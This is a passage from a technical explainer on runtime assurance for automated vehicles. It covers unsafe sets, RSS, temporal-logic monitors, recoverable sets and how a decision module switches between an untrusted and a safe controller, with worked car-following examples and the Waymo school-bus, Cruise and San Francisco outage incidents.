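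Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the conditions in which a vehicle may operate into many small regions, such as "flat, dry road" or "hill with possible ice", each with its own limits on the parameters. The vehicle then needs the long distance only where ice is plausible. The proof holds within each region, but it is uncertain whether the vehicle has identified the right one. This is at least easier to test, since a simulation can put ice on a road the vehicle has classified as dry.

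Other critics object that the distances are too long for normal traffic. Always leaving 56.5 m at 72 km/h encourages other drivers to cut in, and each cut-in forces the car to brake again. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which argues for RSS, points out that a stricter guarantee would make this problem far worse, because a car that had to rule out every rear-end collision would have to assume that each leader could brake like a race car. If a leader could stop instantly, the minimum distance in the example would be 81.5 m. This is a good argument for assuming some limit on the leader's braking, but not for any particular limit.

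Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values. The engineering association IEEE (2026) has done some of the preparatory work with a standard on the assumptions that such safety models make about other road users. It extended the standard in May 2026 to cover more situations and kinds of road user. Testers still have to state the values they used, because "complies with RSS" means little without them.

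RSS guarantees only that a car won't cause an accident if the assumptions of RSS hold. It can't rule out every collision, because a car boxed in on all sides can't prevent its neighbours from hitting it. A test run can therefore end in a collision without any breach of RSS, and the tester should record collisions and breaches separately. Hasuo notes that the rules can help to assign liability after a crash.

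### Beyond collisions

The edge of the road can be an unsafe set too. In a lane 3.5 m wide, the centre of a car 1.9 m wide has to stay within 0.8 m of the middle of the lane. If the car is 4.8 m long and at an angle of 5° to the lane, its corners stick out further and the limit falls to 0.6 m. An unsafe set defined without the car's heading would leave out states in which a front wheel has crossed the line.

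A place can be unsafe even when there is nobody there to hit. In 2026, Waymo recalled software that could drive into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA also listed a recall that year of cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. A tester can represent either place as a polytope on the map, adding the time when the closure begins or the depth above which the water is unsafe. But the unsafe set only defines what counts as a failure. To find out whether the car would recognise the place, the tester also has to simulate the sensor data that the cones or water would produce.

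Other rules concern the order of events, so no single state can show a violation. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, and its main operators are "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about overtaking a bicycle. If the car is behind the bicycle at a safe distance and will eventually be in front of it, then from the next moment it must keep a safe distance until it is in front. A car that never overtakes satisfies this rule without being tested, so a tester should report how many runs met the precondition (the "if" part) as well as how many broke the rule.

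*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) shows how to turn a rule about behavior over time into an unsafe set. The rule is translated into a monitor, a machine with a few internal states that change as events occur. One of these states means that the rule has been broken and nothing that happens later can satisfy it. If the simulation state includes the monitor's state as well as the vehicle's, the unsafe set is every combination in which the monitor is in this violation state.

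An unsafe set can express only rules that a finite run can break. "Eventually reach the destination" has no unsafe set, because a car that hasn't arrived after ten minutes might still get there. A mission-level requirement like this needs a deadline.

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, can give each run a signed margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it doesn't. The size of the margin shows by how much, which a yes-or-no verdict leaves out. For the rule "the gap is always more than 5 m", the margin at each moment is the gap minus 5 m, and the margin of the run is the smallest of these values. If the rule says "eventually" instead of "always", the margin of the run is the largest value. When two rules are joined with "and", the combined margin is the smaller of their margins.

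| Run from a gap of 12 m | Smallest gap (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe controller, starting at 24 m/s | 9.80 | +4.80 |
| Untrusted controller, starting at 23 m/s | 5.68 | +0.68 |
| Untrusted controller, starting at 24 m/s | 4.80 | −0.20 |

Two of these runs pass, but one passes so narrowly that a slightly slower brake could make it fail. Margins are harder to combine when the rules use different units. If a car is 0.7 m clear of the gap limit and 0.5 m/s below the speed limit, taking the smaller number as the overall margin is meaningless. The tester has to divide each margin by a typical value first, and the choice of values affects which rule looks closest to failing.

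### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and remain stopped. Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly broke this rule in Austin during the 2025–26 school year. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo that the school district had documented 19 cases by late 2025 and had asked the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times.

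Waymo explained one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car stopped or stopping for a school bus could wrongly register that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

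If the unsafe set contained only collisions, a simulation of these encounters would have recorded no failures. A decision module with the same unsafe set would also predict no collision and leave the untrusted controller in charge as it drove past the bus. By contrast, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defined the behaviour under investigation without reference to contact. The definition covers passing a bus that is about to load or unload passengers, is doing so, or is finishing, and passing at any time while the stop arm is out.

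A test needs two rules to cover this. The simpler one is that the car is never alongside the bus while the arm is out, which a tester can write as an ordinary unsafe set. This rule would catch the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then carried on. The other rule is that a car that has stopped for the bus stays stopped until the arm is in, which requires a monitor that records the stop. Strictly, the "until" operator also requires that the arm eventually goes in, so a run that ended with the car still waiting properly would count as a violation. The tester should use the weaker form of the operator, which allows the car to wait until the end of the run.

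Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The district's count had risen to 23 by the end of January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). One of the later cases had a different cause. In its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the US transport accident investigator NTSB reports that a car stopped for a bus on 12 January and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

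A test that took the state of the bus from the car's software would have passed this run, because the software stopped treating the signals as active after the remote assistant's answer. The unsafe set therefore has to use the true position of the stop arm. To reproduce the failure in simulation, the scenario would also need a model of the remote assistant that includes wrong answers.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported during its investigation had happened after the update. Waymo told Reuters it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but citations count only the violations that somebody records and the police act on.

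### Too small or too large

A small change to the boundary can reverse a test result. With a limit of 4.5 m instead of 5 m, all three runs in the table of margins pass. With 6 m, both runs of the untrusted controller fail. The car is the same in each case, so the tester should choose and justify the boundary before seeing any results.

An unsafe set that is too small leaves failures uncounted, as with the school buses, but one that is too large can make the test uninformative. Suppose the tester counts any gap shorter than the RSS distance as unsafe in the car-following example. A test car at 24 m/s then needs a gap of 84.5 m, so a run that starts at 12 m has already failed. If the tester moves the start back, a decision module that keeps the car out of the unsafe set will take control from the untrusted controller long before the car reaches the 10 m gap that controller aims for, and the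 run will mostly test the safe controller.

Large unsafe sets are also a problem when a test is meant to find weaknesses. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic situations, replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones based on physical limits. According to the paper, the caution of the RSS formula is desirable on the road but counterproductive in a search for critical cases, where the situations of interest are those in which a car can only just avoid a crash.

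Adding more rules to the unsafe set can eventually leave the car with no safe option. If an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, the car may have to cross the stop line to let it through, and an unsafe set that includes both crossing the line and blocking the ambulance makes failure certain. In Waymo's software, staying out of a bus's way conflicted with staying stopped for it, and the recall changed which took priority. A tester can define collisions, breaches of the 5 m buffer and violations of each traffic rule as separate unsafe sets, and state in advance which of them the car may enter to avoid another.

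## Choosing the untrusted and safe controllers

Once the unsafe set is fixed, the safe controller determines how close to it the untrusted controller may take the vehicle. A car that can stop quickly can be allowed closer. The recoverable set defines this limit precisely: it contains the states from which the safe controller can keep the vehicle out of the unsafe set.

### The recoverable set

Miller and colleagues define it with two conditions. Let B be the unsafe set, and let S(q) be the state that follows state q after one step of the safe controller. A set of states R is recoverable if

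R ∩ B = ∅, and S(q) ∈ R for every q in R

The first condition keeps every unsafe state out of R. The second means that the safe controller never takes the vehicle out of R, so a vehicle that is in R when the safe controller takes over can never reach an unsafe state. If two sets meet both conditions, so does their union, so there is one largest recoverable set, which is what people usually mean by "the" recoverable set. Miller and colleagues also prove that a decision module keeps the vehicle safe if it never lets the vehicle leave a recoverable set.

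In the car-following example, call the gap g and the closing speed w (the test car's speed minus the leader's). Full braking takes 4 m/s off the closing speed every second, so the speeds match after w/4 seconds. The average closing speed during that time is w/2, so the gap shrinks by w/2 × w/4 = w²/8. The car stays out of the unsafe set if

g > 5 + w²/8

When w is zero or negative the gap isn't shrinking, and anything over 5 m will do.

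The second condition also holds. After t seconds of braking, the gap is g − wt + 2t² and the closing speed is w − 4t. Subtracting (w − 4t)²/8 from the new gap gives g − w²/8, the same value as at the start, so a car that begins to brake inside the set stays inside it.

If the safe controller brakes at only 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by w²/4 instead.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Gap must exceed, braking at 4 m/s² (m) | Gap must exceed, braking at 2 m/s² (m) |
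|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 13 | 21 |
| 12 | 23 | 41 |

The weaker safe controller leaves the untrusted one much less time before a handover becomes urgent. In the run that starts with a gap of 12 m and a speed of 24 m/s, the same untrusted controller can accelerate for 0.4 s if the safe controller brakes at 4 m/s², but for only 0.2 s if it brakes at 2 m/s². A tester who finds that a decision module interrupts too often should therefore check whether the safe controller brakes too gently.

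The formula assumes continuous motion, so it slightly underestimates the gap needed in the simulation, which moves the car at its old speed for the whole of each step. This adds w/20 metres to the gap needed. At 0.5 s in the same run, the gap is 9.6 m and the closing speed is 6 m/s. The formula requires more than 9.5 m, so the state counts as recoverable, but full braking from there leaves an unsafe gap of 4.8 m. A tester has to derive the set from the simulator's own equations or add a margin that covers the difference.

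A controller labelled safe can still cause a collision. One example is RTAEval's proportional safe controller with the constants used earlier (k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.4) and commands limited to 4 m/s² either way. From a gap of 12 m and a speed of 24 m/s, it lets the gap shrink to 6.9 m, whereas full braking would have kept it at 9.8 m. If the test car instead starts 30 m behind the leader and at the leader's speed, the controller accelerates to close the distance and brakes too late. The car is still closing at about 10 m/s when the gap reaches 10 m, and it hits the leader. That starting state looks harmless but is outside this controller's recoverable set. A larger k₂ would damp the approach, but a tester only learns that one is needed by working out the set or running the safe controller alone from many states.

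Such a simple derivation is not always possible. Miller and colleagues found a formula for their own car-following scenario, but they note that the set is hard to compute in general, and they did without it in their aircraft and fleet scenarios.

### What each manoeuvre assumes

A safe controller could brake behind the leader. The common alternatives on a road are changing lane, pulling over and coming to a complete stop.

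| Manoeuvre | Grip | Following traffic | Sensors | Free space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to the leader's speed | Enough for the assumed braking | Must absorb a modest drop in speed | Gap and closing speed ahead | None beyond the lane |
| Change lane | Enough sideways grip, less if also braking | Nobody arriving fast in the next lane | Side and rear views, lane edges | A gap in the next lane |
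| Pull over | Usually little, but the verge may be loose | Cyclists and cars on the near side | Kerb, map position, anything close to or under the car | An empty place at the roadside |
| Stop in lane | Enough for the full stopping distance | Must stop as well, or go round | Enough to know when it is safe to move again | None for the car, but it blocks the lane |

Changing lane can avoid a collision when there isn't enough room to brake. Suppose the test car can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² and has to move 3.5 m. If it speeds up for half of that distance and slows down for the other half, the move takes 2√(3.5/4) = 1.87 s. At a closing speed of w m/s, the car gains 1.87w metres on the leader in that time. At 8 m/s the lane change needs a gap of 20 m and braking needs 13 m. At 20 m/s, as when a car comes upon a stationary queue, the lane change needs 42 m and braking needs 55 m. The two distances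 are equal at about 15 m/s. Above that speed the lane change needs less room, because braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed and lane-change distance grows only linearly. The calculation ignores the time it takes to turn the wheels and assumes that the next lane is clear.

The car behind matters more when the test car stops than when it slows to match another car's speed. If both cars start at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by the test car's drop in speed times the following driver's reaction time. With a reaction time of 1 s, slowing from 24 to 20 m/s shrinks the gap by 4 m, and braking to a standstill shrinks it by 24 m. A follower 10 m behind avoids a crash in the first case but not in the second. Braking at the wrong moment is also a real defect, for which the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems in August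 2024. Their software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to the recall summary *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024).

Many designs nevertheless assume that a vehicle is safe once it has stopped. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) uses stopping as the backup for a four-legged robot. Its filter predicts the stopping manoeuvre at 20 future moments and checks each of them against 120 laser range readings. It also requires the manoeuvre to end in a state that the robot can hold safely. Standing still is a sensible choice for that state when the robot is among fixed obstacles. On a street, other road users keep moving, so whether a stationary car is safe depends on where it stands and what has just happened.

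### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), according to the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. She survived with serious injuries.

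In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timing from the published investigation. The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 s later. About 0.05 s after stopping, it started to pull over by itself, and it reached 7.7 mph with her underneath. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. It finally stopped 8.8 s after the impact because the software reacted when her body made a wheel slip. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

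Pulling over was the intended fallback. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on the type of collision, including which part of the car was hit. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 systems and changed the software so that the car would stay put in the same circumstances.

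So the crash is evidence against moving again automatically after a collision, and it somewhat favours stopping. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff before any further movement. He suggests that the designers may have preferred otherwise because Cruise had been heavily criticised for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the standard defining it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimises it.

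The recoverable set would not have helped here, because a car that has hit somebody is already in the unsafe set, and the definition guarantees nothing about what the safe controller does from there. A simulation that ends at first contact can't reveal this failure either. Testing for it requires a separate scenario that begins just after a collision and has its own unsafe set, such as all states in which the car is moving with a person under it or touching it.

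### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait in place for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many requests came at once that answers were delayed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

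Waymo (2026) later gave the California regulator more detail. The requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo reasonably notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

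*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how stopped Waymo cars affected other people during the outage. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way, and fire crews found Waymo cars in their path at two fires. One public transport vehicle was held up for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It concedes that its records can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage, and believes they leave out many incidents.

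Stopping and asking for help is a sound fallback for one car at one junction, but it fails when hundreds of cars need the same staff at once. Delays grow quickly once requests exceed what the staff can handle. Waymo's filing doesn't give its staffing, so as an invented example, suppose 20 workers take a minute each per request. At 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Stalled cars can also block each other. According to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, some robotaxis did this, so clearing the jam might require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

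Waymo's cars would have passed a test with one vehicle and an instant reply from the remote worker. The scenario needs many vehicles, a model of the queue of requests, and an unsafe set that includes blocking an emergency vehicle. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars there need to ask for help less often.

No fixed ranking of the manoeuvres fits both cases, because the Cruise car should have stayed where it was and many of the Waymo cars should have moved on. A safe controller that can only stop is easy to verify, but the tester has to show that stopping is acceptable wherever a handover might occur.

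### Several backups instead of one

A design can include more than one safe controller and choose among them. In the car-following example, a car that could either brake or change lane could recover from any state where at least one of the two works. At a closing speed of 20 m/s with the next lane free, having both options reduces the required gap from 55 m to 42 m. The decision module must record which manoeuvre justified its last approval, because braking when only a lane change would work ends in a crash.

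*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* develops this idea for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The researchers generated 24 versions of one path-following method with different settings and computed the states from which each version provably recovers. This took about 100 minutes per version on a laptop. They kept two versions as backups. One drives at 1 m/s and recovers from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and tends to recover faster. The decision module accepts an untrusted command if either backup could recover from the resulting state. During a recovery, it can switch from the slow backup to the fast one once the fast one is certain to succeed.

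The proven region also depends on how sharply the path bends. The researchers computed a separate region for each range of curvature, and while the robot drives, the module uses only the states shared by the regions for all the curvature ranges ahead. On a gentle stretch, this excludes fewer states than a single region valid for every bend would. The checks took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, within a 50 ms control cycle.

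In 1,000 simulated runs of each design, with idealised motion, the robot always stayed within the limit. When a backup took over, the robot had strayed from its path by an average of 0.41 m with the slow backup alone, 0.39 m with the fast one alone and 0.44 m with the pair. Recovery took 2.82 s with the slow backup, 2.34 s with the fast one and 2.46 s with the pair. So the pair lets the untrusted controller stray about 3 cm further before takeover than the slow backup alone, which is a small gain.

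On the physical robot, the advantage came with some violations of the 1 m limit. When the module predicted ten steps ahead (half a second), neither backup alone broke the limit in a total of 86 interventions, but the pair broke it in 3 of 43, with a worst deviation of 1.11 m, when the module switched directly to the fast backup. These numbers are small, but the extra switches could plausibly explain the violations, because each one relies on the model being right at that moment, and the model left out effects such as wheel slip. There were no violations with 15 steps. Tests of such a design should include the switches between backups, as well as each backup from its own certified states.

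### What each untrusted controller tests

The untrusted controller in the car-following example is a bang-bang controller, which commands only full acceleration or full braking. It is a good first choice because its behaviour is repeatable, it approaches danger quickly, and a tester can check the results by hand. But it makes only one kind of mistake. It brakes at any gap of 10 m or less, so testing with it might never reveal a bug in the decision module that affects only small gaps. If the test car starts 9 m behind the leader at the same speed, the bang-bang controller drops back. A controller that accelerates fully from there gives the module 0.9 s to take over.

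A learned policy makes the mistakes that people want protection from, but it may make them rarely. In three other runs, a neural network trained to imitate a human operator controlled the delivery robot. It needed one brief intervention per run, excluding the start and end of each, and never strayed more than 0.41 m. This is encouraging about the network but weak evidence about the backups, because they were barely used.

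How a policy was trained also matters. Cinun and Hu trained theirs with the safety filter switched on, so it learned from the corrected commands. When they left the filter's exact effect on each command out of the training calculation, success in their most altered simulated environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. Their filter adjusts commands instead of handing over to a second controller, so the size of the effect may be different in Simplex designs. But a policy trained around one safe controller can behave differently with another, so a tester who replaces the safe controller should retest the pair.

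Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data, such as the ones behind chatbots, and some vehicle developers now use them for planning. Zheng and colleagues describe their behaviour as stochastic and opaque. A model can produce different plans for the same traffic situation, so testing each situation once is not enough. It can also misunderstand the situation. For example, a planner might misread a police officer's gesture and plan a smooth trajectory through a closed road. A test will catch this error only if the unsafe set includes the closed road.

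Large models can also be slow. If a planner takes a second to reply and the car keeps following its last command of +4 m/s², a 12 m gap closing at 4 m/s becomes a 6.2 m gap closing at 8 m/s. Recovery would then need over 13 m. The test should include late and missing replies to find out whether the decision module keeps checking an old command while it waits.

Engineers can create dangerous situations when they need them by deliberately making the untrusted controller faulty, a technique called fault injection. In the delivery robot's simulations, the researchers reversed the untrusted controller's turning command for three seconds, so that it steered away from the path whenever it should have steered back. Other useful faults are a frozen output, a command at the wrong scale and rapid alternation between extremes. Each tests whether the module detects that fault in time, and a handful of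 them can exercise the backup more than hours of competent driving.

The choice of untrusted controller depends on the claim being tested. Testing whether a particular planner and backup stay safe in particular situations requires the real planner. But runtime assurance is often promoted with a much stronger claim, that the vehicle stays safe whatever the untrusted controller does. A single harmful sequence of commands refutes this claim, and well-behaved controllers are unlikely to produce one. The test therefore needs hostile controllers, which choose the most dangerous command available at each step. If the only other vehicle is ahead, that command is full acceleration. If a truck is close behind, it may be sudden braking. A controller that stays near the edge of the recoverable set may also expose rounding errors or delays that always choosing the most dangerous command would miss. Passing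 all these tests doesn't establish the stronger claim, which requires a mathematical proof.

Hostile controllers are a poor guide to everyday performance. They constantly force handovers, so a buyer can't judge a competent planner by the share of time that a hostile one spends in charge. Testers should report runs with hostile controllers separately from runs with competent planners.

### Faults that reach both controllers

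All the faults in the previous paragraphs affect the untrusted controller but not the safe one, whereas real faults can affect both. In the car-following example, a radar that overestimates the gap makes the untrusted controller accelerate and the decision module wait too long.

Sharing a part can greatly reduce the benefit of having two controllers. If each controller fails independently on one trip in 1,000, both fail on one trip in a million. If they also share a sensor that fails unnoticed on one trip in 100,000, both fail on about 11 trips in a million. The sensor causes about 10 of those 11 failures, so improving either controller would hardly change the total.

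The Cruise crash followed this pattern, because the perception failure before the collision also led the car to choose the wrong fallback. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car drove on because it was wrong about where the pedestrian was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman notes that the car diagnosed the impact using its object tracking from just before the collision, and at that range its own body hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar.

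The two controllers can also fail together if they share code. In several of Miller and colleagues' scenarios, the safe controller is a variant of the untrusted one that doesn't speed up to catch the leader. This is convenient for comparing decision modules, but in a real vehicle a bug in the shared code would disable both controllers. The shared part can also be outside the vehicle, as the remote staff were for Waymo's cars.

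A tester can look for such faults by listing every input, program and service that both controllers use, then making each one fail in turn while both are running. Injecting an error into the gap measurement before either controller receives it is a much harder test than injecting the same error into the untrusted controller's command. Where a shared part can't be removed, an independent measurement may limit the harm. For example, the Cruise software never detected the person under the car, but its separate check for wheel slip ended the dragging.

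## Deciding which controller drives

The decision module has to leave the untrusted controller in charge for as long as possible and still hand over to the safe controller in time. Always choosing the safe controller would be safe, but the untrusted controller would never be used. Designs differ mainly in what they predict before they approve a command.

### Looking ahead

In the simplest design, the module copies the current state into a simulation model of the vehicle at each step and runs the untrusted controller in that model for a fixed time, the look-ahead horizon. If none of the predicted states is unsafe, the untrusted controller keeps control. Otherwise the safe controller takes over. Miller and colleagues call this design SimRTA and cite a collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft that used the same strategy.

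A single simulation follows one possible future, but measurement errors or disturbances can make the real one different. Checking a reachable set instead, which Miller and colleagues call ReachRTA, allows for these differences. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built a module that does this for a one-tenth-scale race car. It computes every position the car could reach if it carried out the untrusted controller's command, and does the same for an opposing car, assuming the opponent keeps its speed and direction for a short time. The safe controller takes over if the car's reachable set touches a wall, an obstacle or the opponent's set. The module does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, so it could supervise both neural networks and conventional path-following programs.

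Both designs can hand over too late. In the car-following run that starts with a gap of 12 m and a speed of 24 m/s, the untrusted controller takes the car into the unsafe set at 1.8 s. A module with a 1 s horizon first predicts this at 0.8 s, but the last handover that could have helped was at 0.4 s. By 0.8 s the untrusted controller is already braking as hard as it can, so the safe controller issues the same command and the gap still falls to 4.8 m.

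A reachable set doesn't fix this. Suppose the module accounts for every command between full braking and full acceleration. From the same starting state, the gap after 1 s is then between 6.2 and 9.8 m, and none of the reachable states is unsafe. But at 6.2 m the car is closing at 8 m/s and can no longer recover.

Miller and colleagues reduce the problem to a system with three states, here called start, edge and crash. Only crash is unsafe. From start, the safe controller stays at start and the untrusted controller moves to edge. From edge, both controllers lead to crash. A module that looks one step ahead from start predicts edge, which is not unsafe, so it approves the untrusted controller. The vehicle then moves to edge and can no longer avoid a crash.

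Looking further ahead would work for this system, but not in general. If we replace edge with a chain of ten states that leads only to crash, a module that looks ten steps ahead still approves the first step. The car-following example has such chains too, and they get longer with speed. A look-ahead of 1.4 s is enough in the run above, but at a closing speed of 20 m/s the car has to start braking about 55 m from the leader. If it accelerates there instead, it takes about 2 s to reach the unsafe set, so a module that looks 1.4 s ahead detects the danger too late.

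Looking ahead as many steps as there are states always works if the system has finitely many states and no randomness, the vehicle starts in the recoverable set, and the untrusted controller has no memory. A run that long must repeat a state, after which it follows the same loop forever. But if four numbers describe the state and each has a thousand possible values, the look-ahead would be a trillion steps.

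### Switching on the recoverable set

The remedy is to compare the prediction with the recoverable set instead of the unsafe set. The module uses the untrusted controller if its next command would leave the vehicle in a recoverable set R, and the safe controller otherwise. Miller and colleagues prove by induction that this rule is safe:

1. The vehicle starts in R, by assumption.
2. Suppose it is in R at some step. If the module picks the untrusted controller, the next state is in R, because the rule allows that choice only then. If the module picks the safe controller, the next state is also in R, because by definition the safe controller never takes the vehicle out of a recoverable set.
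3. Every state of the run is therefore in R, and R contains no unsafe states.

The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so it also covers any controller that a developer installs later. It does assume that the module predicts the next state correctly and never misses a step.

In the car-following run, the rule first rejects a command at 0.4 s. Accelerating would lead to a gap of 9.6 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, but recovery from that speed takes just over 9.8 m. The safe controller therefore brakes for one step of 0.1 s. At 0.5 s the untrusted controller has also started to brake, so the module gives control back to it. The gap never falls below 5.96 m, so this one step is enough to keep the run out of the unsafe set.

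A hostile controller that always applies full acceleration also loses control at 0.4 s. It regains control for a single step at 0.7 s and never again. The car ends up 5.04 m behind the leader at the leader's speed, with the safe controller in charge. In a real vehicle, such brief returns can be a nuisance because they would feel like a foot tapping the pedals, so designers often require extra margin before the untrusted controller regains control.

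### NASA's machine-checked version

The induction treats time as a series of steps, but a real vehicle keeps moving between two checks. Slagel and colleagues at NASA dealt with this by writing the Simplex design as a program that mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions. They then proved a general rule about it in PVS, software that checks every step of a proof. The rule involves a switching condition, which the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, and a handover condition, which has to be true whenever the safe controller takes over. An engineer who wants to use the rule has to prove three things:

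- at the start, the vehicle is safe and at least one of the two conditions is true;
- if the untrusted controller runs from a safe state under the monitor, the vehicle stays safe, and the handover condition is true whenever the switching condition has failed;
- from any state that meets the handover condition, the safe controller keeps the vehicle safe for however long it runs.

The whole system therefore always stays safe, even if the untrusted controller is almost a black box. In the NASA example, a car has to keep its distance from a wall, and the proof assumes only that the untrusted controller's acceleration is positive and below a stated limit.

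Slagel and colleagues discovered while working on the proof that they needed a limit on τ. The car-following example shows why. In τ seconds of full acceleration, the gap shrinks by wτ + 2τ², where w is the closing speed, and the closing speed rises by 4τ. For the car to be recoverable at the next check, the gap now must exceed

5 + w²/8 + 2wτ + 4τ²

At a closing speed of 6 m/s, checking every 0.1 s adds 1.24 m to the gap needed, and checking every 0.5 s adds 7 m.

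Because the proof was checked by machine, the conclusion very probably follows from the three facts. The check doesn't establish that those facts hold for a particular car, whose brakes may be weaker than the equations assume or whose sensors may be wrong. The rule also doesn't specify when the untrusted controller gets control back. Slagel and colleagues suggest a second, stricter condition for this, which implies the switching condition and which the safe controller can reach and then maintain.

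### When the safe rule is too strict

Miller and colleagues change one transition in their three-state system to show that switching controllers based on the recoverable set can needlessly keep the untrusted controller from driving. From edge, the untrusted controller now returns to start, while the safe controller still leads to crash. The only recoverable state is start, so the rule never lets the untrusted controller drive. But if the untrusted controller drove all the time, the vehicle would alternate between start and edge and never crash.

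Similarly, suppose a road vehicle's safe controller can only brake, which takes 55 m at a closing speed of 20 m/s. The module will then stop an untrusted controller from changing lane at 50 m, even if the next lane is free and the manoeuvre would succeed.

How serious this is depends on what information the module has about the untrusted controller. Outside the largest recoverable set, the safe controller alone can't prevent a violation, so safety depends on the untrusted controller taking actions that do. Without any information about that controller, the strict rule is the best available. A module can safely allow more only if it has information about what the untrusted controller will do.

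### Checking a backup plan at every step

Computing a whole recoverable set is often impractical, but the module only needs to know whether the next state is in it. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed finding out by simulation. At each step, the module

1. predicts the state after one step of the untrusted controller;
2. simulates the safe controller from that state for up to N steps;
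3. approves the untrusted controller if the simulated vehicle reaches a state that the safe controller can provably hold forever, without entering the unsafe set on the way;
4. uses the safe controller if the simulation fails.

Model predictive shielding simulates the safe controller, whereas SimRTA simulates the untrusted one and stops at an arbitrary time. The shielding simulation must end in a permanently safe state, which in the car-following example is any state with a gap over 5 m and no closing speed. At 0.4 s, the predicted gap is 9.6 m and the simulated braking takes the car into the unsafe set, so the module switches to the safe controller at the same moment as the exact rule.

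If the simulation runs out of steps or computing time, the module treats this as a failure, so a slow computer makes it more cautious but not less safe. The simulation's computation grows in proportion to N, whereas the time needed to prove in advance that the safe controller works from every state can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

Bastani divides the safe controller into two parts. The first brings the vehicle to rest and can be a trained neural network, since the module checks its plan each time. The second keeps the vehicle at rest and must be proven to work. This is trivial for a parked car, but a pole balanced upright on a cart falls at the slightest push, so Bastani uses a feedback controller and computes a region around the balance point in which it provably works.

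The guarantee requires exactly known motion without randomness, accurate perception and a starting state from which the safe controller can keep the vehicle safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relaxes the first requirement by learning the vehicle's motion from data. Its module checks that a whole region of likely states returns to safety within N steps, and safety is then guaranteed only with high probability. A tester should ask what such a probability refers to. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out that if the controller may keep proposing new commands after each rejection, a check that wrongly passes 5% of bad commands can have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

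### Black-box Simplex

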